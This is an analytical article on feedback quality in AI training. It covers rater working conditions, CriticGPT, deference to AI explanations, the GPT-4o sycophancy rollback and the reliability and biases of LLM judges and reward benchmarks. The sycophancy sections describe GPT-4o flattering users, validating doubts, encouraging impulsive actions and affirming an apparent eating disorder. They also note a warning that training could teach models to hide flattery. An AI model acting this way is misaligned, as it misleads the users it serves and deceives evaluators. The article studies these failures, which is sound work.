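GlobalLogic used to tell raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under newer guidelines, which TechCrunch saw in December 2024 and Android Authority quotes, they had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". They also had to note that they did not know the subject. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* covered the change, and Kowatek's repost includes Google's reply that raters "perform a wide range of tasks" across its products.

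Claims about time pressure rest largely on workers' accounts. One GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that her time limit per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces this part of the Guardian's report, which drew on interviews with ten raters. Bloomberg had earlier reported that workers rating Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*.

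Google told Futurism, in *AI Grunt Work*, that the ratings help measure performance but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, bad ratings would not enter the reward directly, but they could still mislead Google about which version of a model is better. GlobalLogic declined to comment for an article in The Nation (2025) about its workers' demands for better pay and job security.

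Raters may also use a chatbot to do their work. Wen and colleagues dismissed programming evaluators for cheating, including submitting evaluations that appeared to be written by ChatGPT. They also disabled copying in the grading interface so that evaluators could not paste programs into a chatbot. This was a research project with only 20 initial programming evaluators, so we cannot infer from it how common the practice is in commercial work.

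### Showing raters a model's critique

To help raters notice mistakes, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to quote parts of an answer and explain what might be wrong with them (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

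For code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human critics reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of 50 minutes on each critique, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because of gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. More time alone would probably not have enabled them to match CriticGPT.

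CriticGPT also invents faults. To choose a critique, OpenAI generated 28 candidates and picked the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which report more real bugs but also more invented or trivial ones. People working alone reported the fewest invented or trivial bugs and ChatGPT the most, with CriticGPT in between. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique reported fewer than CriticGPT alone but more than people without help, and were about as thorough as CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they may have helped mainly by removing false alarms.

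OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

These figures don't measure how much a critique helps a rater, because CriticGPT had already selected the answers in the first group as suspicious. In the other 76% of cases, the reviewer did not think the critique had found a serious problem. OpenAI also did not test whether training on assisted ratings produces a better policy. McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models could introduce consistent biases of their own.

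### When help leads to deference

People who consult a model can end up less accurate than if they had accepted its initial answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four difficult questions each and let them discuss the answers with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's initial answer was right on exactly three of the four. After the conversations, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model's initial answers.

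On the questions the model got wrong, 72 of the 192 people chose the right answer. In 20 of those cases, GPT-3.5 had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. Showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. In a second experiment, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

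Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of a similar risk, that raters given a persuasive explanation may always defer to the assistant. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested which information helps raters without having this effect. Raters checked sentences from Gemini's answers, with or without help from an AI fact-checker that could search the web.

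The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for raters working alone. It checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of checks that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, below that of the raters.

Different groups of raters then saw different parts of the fact-checker's work on these harder sentences. Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw only the fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did better than those without help when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall.

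The best arrangement used the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise took a majority vote of raters who were shown evidence. This was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. Practice may explain some of the difference, because the raters shown evidence worked later and many could have taken part before. In a still later round with unassisted raters, the arrangement was right 90.3% of the time.

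By that round, the accuracy of individual raters working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. Seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the harder sentences, and seeing the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep adjusting the help they give as raters gain experience.

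## User ratings in the reward of GPT-4o

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Unlike paid raters, they are not instructed to check anything first, and the answer is often about them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

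Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as praising poor work or agreeing with a false belief. According to OpenAI, the April model not only complimented users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness for somebody who asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder.

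### The update and OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that there was a problem with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

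OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this explanation "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was published on 2 May and gave more detail about the training.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. Staff test many small changes separately, then combine the promising ones in one model. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone.

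OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. It does not say what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

### How a small term can change the winner

An invented example shows how this could happen. A user plans to put all his savings into a friend's restaurant and asks whether it's a brilliant idea. A candid answer gets 0.70 from the primary signal and has a 55% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer gets 0.66 and has a 95% chance. The reward is

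reward = primary score + v × chance of a thumbs-up

where v is the weight on user feedback.

| Weight v | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.660 |
| 0.05 | 0.728 | 0.708 |
| 0.10 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| 0.20 | 0.810 | 0.850 |

The flattering answer gets the higher total reward once v, the weight on the thumbs-up signal, exceeds 0.1, even though the weight on the primary signal stays the same. This threshold is the gap in primary scores (0.04) divided by the gap in thumbs-up chances (0.40). Nvidia's fixed weighted sum allows the same kind of trade-off.

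If the primary signal had scored the candid answer 0.50 higher, v would have to exceed 1.25 to reverse the order. A small feedback term therefore mostly affects the ranking of answers with similar primary scores. A wrong answer to a maths problem would probably still rank below a correct one, so maths and coding test scores could stay normal while advice became more flattering.

The same arithmetic shows why testing changes one at a time can miss the problem. When v is 0.05, the feedback term cuts the candid answer's lead from 0.04 to 0.02. Suppose a second change, such as one to memory, gives the flattering answer an extra 0.03. That change alone would leave the candid answer 0.01 ahead, but both changes together would put the flattering answer 0.01 ahead.

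### What the tests found before launch

OpenAI tested the combined model offline, on fixed sets of prompts for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to detect that a model praised an ordinary user's bad plan. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress.

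OpenAI then gave the new model to a small share of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The company judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Since the update's reward already included thumbs ratings, good ratings in the test were partly a sign that training had worked as designed, and they couldn't show whether users had received good advice.

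Staff who knew the behaviour rules well also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but no test in its launch process measured sycophancy.

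OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' unease because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B trials overrule the testers' vibe checks. But that is easier to say afterwards, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to know how much their reaction should have counted.

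### Whether people's preferences reward agreement

Evidence that preference data could favour agreement existed well before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model correctly predicted people's preferred answer from these comparisons 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

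Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that most increased an answer's chance of being preferred, though truthfulness also helped. The bias towards agreement was modest, since no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points.

Another experiment tested the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. This was a severe test because Sharma and colleagues had used a similar reward model to pick each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

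Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also tended to prefer corrections that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Unlike these crowdworkers, a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-down on a correction may well hold the false belief being corrected.

Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to praise work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistakes. But it was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning started, and using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced some forms of sycophancy.

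To separate flattery from deserved agreement, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a judge rate how far answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the one that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

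| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, people had only a slight preference for agreement, and much of it was for agreement with true claims. Chatbot Arena's voters were an exception, as they favoured agreement most strongly when a moral claim was invalid. This is worrying for anyone who trains on user ratings, because these voters judge answers to their own prompts, much as ChatGPT's users do. The analysis did not train any models on these votes.

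People may also blame preference training too much for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Pretraining and imitating example answers had already produced at least 92% of the sycophancy the models showed after preference training. One model's largest increase after those two stages, from 81.8% to 93.5% on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came during reinforcement learning that followed preference training. However, these models learned from fixed pairs of answers, so the results provide little evidence about a reward built from live users' clicks.

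### What OpenAI's account can establish

The earlier version gave more balanced answers, so the rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem, but it doesn't show which part. Each GPT-4o update involved new post-training (the stages after pretraining), and OpenAI's post-training includes imitation of example answers as well as reinforcement learning. A change in the example answers could also have made the model more flattering.

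To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to train two copies of the model that differed only in that signal and compare their sycophancy. It has published no such comparison, and no sycophancy scores for the versions before and after the update. OpenAI is suitably cautious, giving only an "early assessment" that the changes "may have played a part". It is also a little unclear whether the signal was new. OpenAI's first account describes learning from thumbs ratings as part of how it shapes its models, while the second says that the update introduced an additional reward based on them.

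OpenAI's account of its own decisions is more reliable than its account of what caused the problem. The company knows which tests it ran and why it launched, and it has little reason to invent the embarrassing admission that it overruled its testers. Outsiders have to rely on the company's own list of possible causes.

OpenAI said that memory, one of the suspected causes, sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested 14 models by placing a short profile of the user directly before a question. The profile increased the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The experiment shows that memory could have contributed to the April model's sycophancy, but it does not establish that it did, because the users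 were synthetic and the April model was not tested.

### New launch rules and a score for flattery

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Testers' impressions could be enough to block a launch, even if A/B test results looked good. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let some volunteers try new models early.

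For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score in the training reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In the restaurant example with v at 0.20, a penalty of just over 0.04 on the flattering answer would give the candid answer the higher reward again.

On OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real traffic, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. Both results depend on how OpenAI scores sycophancy, and the card gives no figure for how well those scores match human judgement. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the short-term improvement but warns that training against obvious flattery could eventually teach models to hide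 it better.

This progress is hard to follow in later reporting because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy. The card does describe a related launch decision. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but online trials showed no increase in bad replies. OpenAI launched the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulations were deliberately difficult, and Sol still did better than the version from May, but the decision shows that a warning from offline tests does not automatically block a launch.

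Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

### Flattery in current models

A model can stop flattering people by becoming cold, so a useful test has to measure both flattery and coldness. *FIGS* (2026) does this with about 390 conversations that test for sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserves some validation. With its ordinary prompt, GPT-6 Astra had 12 sycophancy failures of the most severe kind, GPT-5.6 Sol had 50 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 81. Every model's most common failure was giving in to user pressure.

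A prompt labelled "factual" cut Gemini's overall sycophancy failure rate from 64% to 7%. But the rate at which Gemini failed to give deserved validation rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.9% to 25.5%. A more carefully tuned prompt kept this rate at or below 1.8% in all four models that received it. With that prompt, GPT-6 Astra failed 8.2% of the sycophancy conversations, compared with 3.1% under the factual prompt.

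*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models from September 2026. Every model gave more considerations for the user's position than against it, though newer models showed no trend towards more sycophancy. Comparing the number of considerations on each side is a crude measure of sycophancy, because a user with a good idea deserves more support than opposition.

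Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only unwarranted agreement with the user's claim. Without a user profile, their 14 models, most of them older than those in *FIGS*, agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases. Their automated grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples. Such checks are uncommon, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites the concern that most sycophancy research relies on judges that nobody has compared with human perception.

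Results can also depend on how researchers access a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares answers from four companies' chat apps with answers from the programming interfaces that most benchmarks use. Social sycophancy differed between the two, so a benchmark score may not reflect the flattery that users see in the app.

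## Model judges tested against human raters

A judge that scores consistently does not necessarily score well. Testing consistency by having the judge grade the same answers again costs almost nothing, while having people check its grades is slow and expensive. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, ran both checks on the same 300 answers and got very different results.

### Two steady judges and nine raters

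The test used 100 questions, 20 each on factual knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, wrote three answers to each. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored every answer three times on a local computer. Their rubric covered correctness, instruction following, relevance, clarity and writing constraints.

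Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen), accounting for about 8% and 12% of the variation in human scores. Llama also scored answers 23 points too high on average, and Qwen nearly 10 points too high.

A judge that gave every answer a score of 70 would be perfectly consistent, but its scores would not distinguish good answers from bad ones. Software settings can also make a judge consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier findings that judges repeat more than 95% of their verdicts at a temperature of 0, which makes a model pick its most probable next word, but sometimes only 70% at a temperature of 1.

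The two judges had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, higher than either had with human raters. A second judge can therefore seem to confirm the first when both make the same mistakes.

Llama's extra 23 points would do little harm in GRPO training, because the method subtracts the average reward for each prompt. How a judge ranks answers to the same question matters more, but Tiwari's correlations don't measure this directly because they pool all 100 questions.

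### Differences between subjects, and the effect of length

The table shows each judge's correlation with the average human score.

| Category | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.592 | 0.678 |
| Instruction following | 0.462 | 0.154 |
| Mathematics | 0.026 | 0.506 |
| Reasoning | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Writing | 0.156 | 0.132 |

Both judges did best on factual questions. Llama's maths scores barely correlated with the human scores and were off by 36 points on average, more than in any other category. With only 60 answers per category, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.25, so the figures for reasoning and writing are too imprecise to show whether the judges differed from each other or did better than chance.

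Answer length explained little of the disagreement between the models and the human raters. Longer answers got slightly higher scores from people and from Llama, and slightly lower scores from Qwen. Controlling for length changed Llama's correlation with people from 0.275 to 0.265 and Qwen's from 0.340 to 0.364. But the answers averaged only 130 characters, or roughly 25 words, so this test could not show whether either model favors long essays.

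### Why an average of nine looks so reliable

The raters agreed almost perfectly. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.967 and never fell below 0.939. Tiwari measured the reliability of the nine raters' average with an intraclass correlation, which was 0.996.

Averaging several raters' scores partly cancels out their random errors. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single-rater reliability of 0.967 rises to 0.996 for the average of nine raters. The gain is small here because the single-rater reliability was already high, but averaging usually makes a large difference. Nvidia's first correctness ratings had a kappa of 0.47, and the average of nine such raters would have a reliability of 0.89. A reader who saw only the 0.89 could easily overestimate the reliability of one rater.

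The choice also affects how good a judge looks, because random error in the human scores limits how closely any judge can match them. If one rater's reliability is 0.47, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.69 with that rater, but 0.94 with the average of nine such raters. Tiwari's raters were so consistent that their errors can't explain the judges' low correlations.

An average correlation of 0.967 is surprisingly high for people scoring reasoning and writing on a 100-point scale. GPT-2's answers may have been either plainly good or plainly bad, but then the judges should have found them easy to score too. Or the raters may have shared a convention missing from the judges' rubric, such as giving almost no points to any wrong answer. In that case, the low correlations between judges and raters would partly reflect different instructions. Tiwari does not describe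 who the raters were or how they were trained, so the reason is unclear. The study is good evidence that a judge's consistency proves little, but it can't show how well leading models grade one another because it used two small judges and a very weak policy.

### Safety judgements in four studies

Studies of safety scoring usually find much closer agreement between judges and people, though the figures depend on what the graders had to decide.

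In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) had GPT-4o label 60,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual raters checked 3,000 of them. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) used two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to score reasoning and final answers for 20 kinds of harm on a scale of 1 to 5. They compared the judges with three people on 80 texts, counting a score of 4 or 5 as unsafe.

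*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) studies refusals that offer psychological support. Two raters and a Qwen judge assessed 50 answers on two yes-or-no criteria and two five-point scales. For *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens scored 150 answers themselves to check a GPT-4.1 mini judge that assessed harmful advice and political flattery.

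The table gives kappas for the first three studies and Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, for the fourth. Where a cell has two figures, each measures the judge's agreement with a different rater.

| Study | Decision | Judge and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | One of four labels | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Li and colleagues | Unsafe reasoning or not | 0.71 | 0.62 |
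| Li and colleagues | Unsafe final answer or not | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Barmina and colleagues | Refuses the request, yes or no | 0.79, 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Barmina and colleagues | Points to outside help, yes or no | 1.00, 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Barmina and colleagues | Psychological grounding, 1 to 5 | 0.26, 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Barmina and colleagues | Relevance to the user, 1 to 5 | 0.19, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Degree of harm | 0.79 | 0.81 |

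Part of the contrast within *PSYCHOSAFE* comes from the scale, because unweighted kappa treats a one-point difference the same as a larger one. On psychological grounding, the judge was within one point of each rater at least 70% of the time. The criterion, whether an answer used a recognisable psychological strategy, was also vague because it didn't specify which strategies count. The two raters, a doctoral student in psychology and a business informatics student, often interpreted it differently. On average, the judge's scores were 0.56 points higher than one rater's and 0.94 points higher than the other's.

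The judge agreed with the raters on grounding about as well as they agreed with each other, but this is weak evidence that the judge is reliable because the raters barely agreed. The judge's overall kappas of 0.61 and 0.57 obscure the low agreement on grounding because they pool all four criteria. Barmina and colleagues use the judge only to compare versions of their model, and warn against relying on its absolute grounding scores.

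Overlapping labels probably lowered agreement between the judge and human raters in *IndicSafe*, because the definition of "safe" included appropriate refusals while "refusal" was also a separate label. Raters were told to mark a response unsafe if it felt "60/40 unsafe", but the judge's prompt had no such rule. Agreement was highest on harmful instructions, with a kappa of 0.71, and lowest on deliberately ambiguous prompts, at 0.56. It also ranged from 0.69 in Hindi to 0.57 in Nepali, so one overall figure can hide the judge's weaker performance in some languages.

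The mix of answers affects measured agreement as much as the wording does. Suppose a judge flags 80% of unsafe answers and passes 95% of safe ones. Its kappa is 0.75 if half the answers are unsafe, but 0.36 if only 2% are. Li and colleagues balanced their 80 texts across different types of failure, and Eshuijs and colleagues chose answers with a wide range of judge scores. Both choices make agreement look better than it would on ordinary conversations, most of which are harmless.

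The choice of human raters also affects the result. Eshuijs and colleagues did the rating in their study themselves, with three raters who knew exactly what they meant by harm, so outside raters would probably agree less. In *Chain of Risk*, the model judges agreed with people more closely than people agreed with one another. As with the physicians on HealthBench, this does not show that the models are better judges of the subject.

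### Order and length

Judges that compare two answers often favour the answer in one position. Zheng and colleagues documented this in 2023, and newer models still do it. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports a test in which four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

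Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on answers to chatbot questions from MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no position bias. GPT-5.4 chose the answer in its favoured position 58% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 63% and Qwen 3 8B 69%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B also had a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95, so their bias was consistent across repeated tests.

A judge with little position bias on one task may have a strong bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only four percentage points from an even split in Norman's test. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, the same model chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders for only one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that order bias is strongest when answers are close in quality. This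 is a problem for training, where a judge often compares several answers from the same policy.

The usual remedy for order bias is to run each comparison twice and count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does. This doubles the number of comparisons and leaves some pairs without a winner. Developers can also reward a judge during training for giving the same verdict in both orders. Scoring answers one at a time avoids the problem.

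Length bias seems to have faded in the best models. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines 15 judges and finds a strong preference for longer, more elaborate answers in cheap ones and none in frontier ones. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between length and verdicts for all 21 of their judges, including the small ones. These correlations are suspiciously low. With about 2,400 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.02, so chance alone should have produced some larger values. And if better answers tend to be longer, even a fair judge's verdicts would correlate somewhat with length.

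That last difficulty also limits the standard remedy, which is to estimate the effect of length statistically and subtract it. A judge's verdicts alone may not show whether it prefers long answers for their length or their quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* recommends subtracting the length effect only under conditions that justify it, and otherwise proposes collecting comparisons or human labels that can separate the effects of length and quality.

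### Familiar text and confident text

A judge may also favour its own answers or those of related models. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that this bias partly reflects a broader preference for text the judge finds predictable. If so, hiding which model wrote an answer would not remove the bias, because the judge would still be responding to predictable wording.

*PSYCHOSAFE* shows how hard this bias is to rule out. The policy and one of the three candidate judges were Qwen models. Barmina and colleagues chose the Qwen judge because it agreed best with both raters, with kappas of 0.61 and 0.57, compared with 0.58 and 0.51 for the runner-up. This suggests that using a Qwen judge caused no large loss of accuracy, but differences this small on 50 answers could be due to chance. Because every answer came from Qwen, the test also couldn't show whether the judge would have favoured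 Qwen's answers over another model's.

A judge from another company can regrade a sample of answers to check whether a model favours its own writing. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, GPT-5.1 wrote and judged the answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 regraded 80 of them. The two judges agreed moderately, although their absolute scores differed. GPT-5.1 wrote all the competing answers, so a preference for its own writing could not favour one side.

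The effect of a confident tone on judges is harder to isolate, because many of the worse answers in RubricBench's misleading pairs were longer or better formatted as well as more confident. To measure tone alone, a developer could rewrite the same answers to sound cautious or assertive and compare the judge's scores, much as Hosking and colleagues varied tone to test human raters. The obvious remedy for any bias toward confident answers is to make the judge check the claims against evidence before it gives an overall grade.

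### What reward-model benchmarks measure

RewardBench, the set of better and worse answers that Nvidia used for its early reward models, has become a poor test of the strongest ones. Wang and colleagues point out that correct answers in its maths section put the result in a box, while wrong ones put it after a heading, so a model can identify the correct answer from the layout. Some of the difficult chat examples also use GPT-4's judgements to label the better answer, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. The original data always lists the better answer first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues randomised the order to prevent this.

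RM-Bench makes such shortcuts less useful. It pairs a correct answer written by GPT-4o with a copy that contains an inserted error, sometimes just one changed word. It also varies the length and formatting, and in the hardest comparisons the wrong answer has the more impressive style. JudgeBench tests whether a grader can tell correct from incorrect answers in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

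Benchmark scores have risen quickly. In early 2025, the best published reward models scored 70.1% on RM-Bench and 64.3% on JudgeBench. That May, Wang and colleagues reached 82.4% and 73.7%, using a different model for each benchmark. Models that wrote a critique before giving a score, and averaged 32 attempts, reached 85.5% and 78.6%. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was choosing the right answer 96.4% of the time on JudgeBench and 95.6% on RewardBench. But developers may still train with a less accurate conventional reward model, because it can cost less than a hundredth as much to run as a judge that writes out its reasoning.

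A judge's rank can differ greatly between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with people's preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. A developer who picks a factuality judge using only a preference benchmark could choose badly.

Even a simple agreement rate needs careful interpretation. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511. A likely explanation is that their agreement rate leaves out the pairs people called ties, while kappa includes them. They attribute such gaps to chance agreement, but this seems less likely because chance agreement would have to be 69% to explain the whole gap, and it would be about 33% with three evenly balanced labels (first answer, second answer, tie).

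### High scores and disappointing policies

Benchmark scores poorly predict which reward model will train the best policy. Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model with their English and multilingual reward models, described earlier, and with an older one. They tested the resulting policies on two sets of realistic user prompts.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy on Arena Hard | Policy on WildBench |
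|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| Nvidia's older model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 | 58.9 |

Of the three reward models, the one that scored highest on RM-Bench produced the weakest policy, and the one that scored lowest produced the second-best. On JudgeBench, the model that produced the best policy ranked first, but the other two were in the wrong order. Each run used different training prompts, so the reward models may not be the only reason the policies differed.

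*R-Align* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison of two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, a newer multi-subject test. Each was then used to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

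Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not always produce a better policy. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model led to longer and longer answers, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

The mismatch arises partly because accuracy counts every ranking error equally. Misranking two terrible answers does no damage if the policy never writes anything like them, but overrating a flaw that the policy can easily produce may ruin the training run. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes accuracy measures that weight errors by the harm they do in training. These measures usually predict the policy's performance better, but the correlation can still be weak.

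*RewardBench 2* (2025) describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF. Its scores are a better guide to best-of-n sampling, where the policy stays fixed, than to reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, it advises developers to use the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model in their own setup instead of simply downloading the top model.

### Correcting a measured rate for the judge's errors

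If people have checked enough of a judge's labels, a developer can correct the rate it reports. The correction needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. The flagged answers include both correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

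Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

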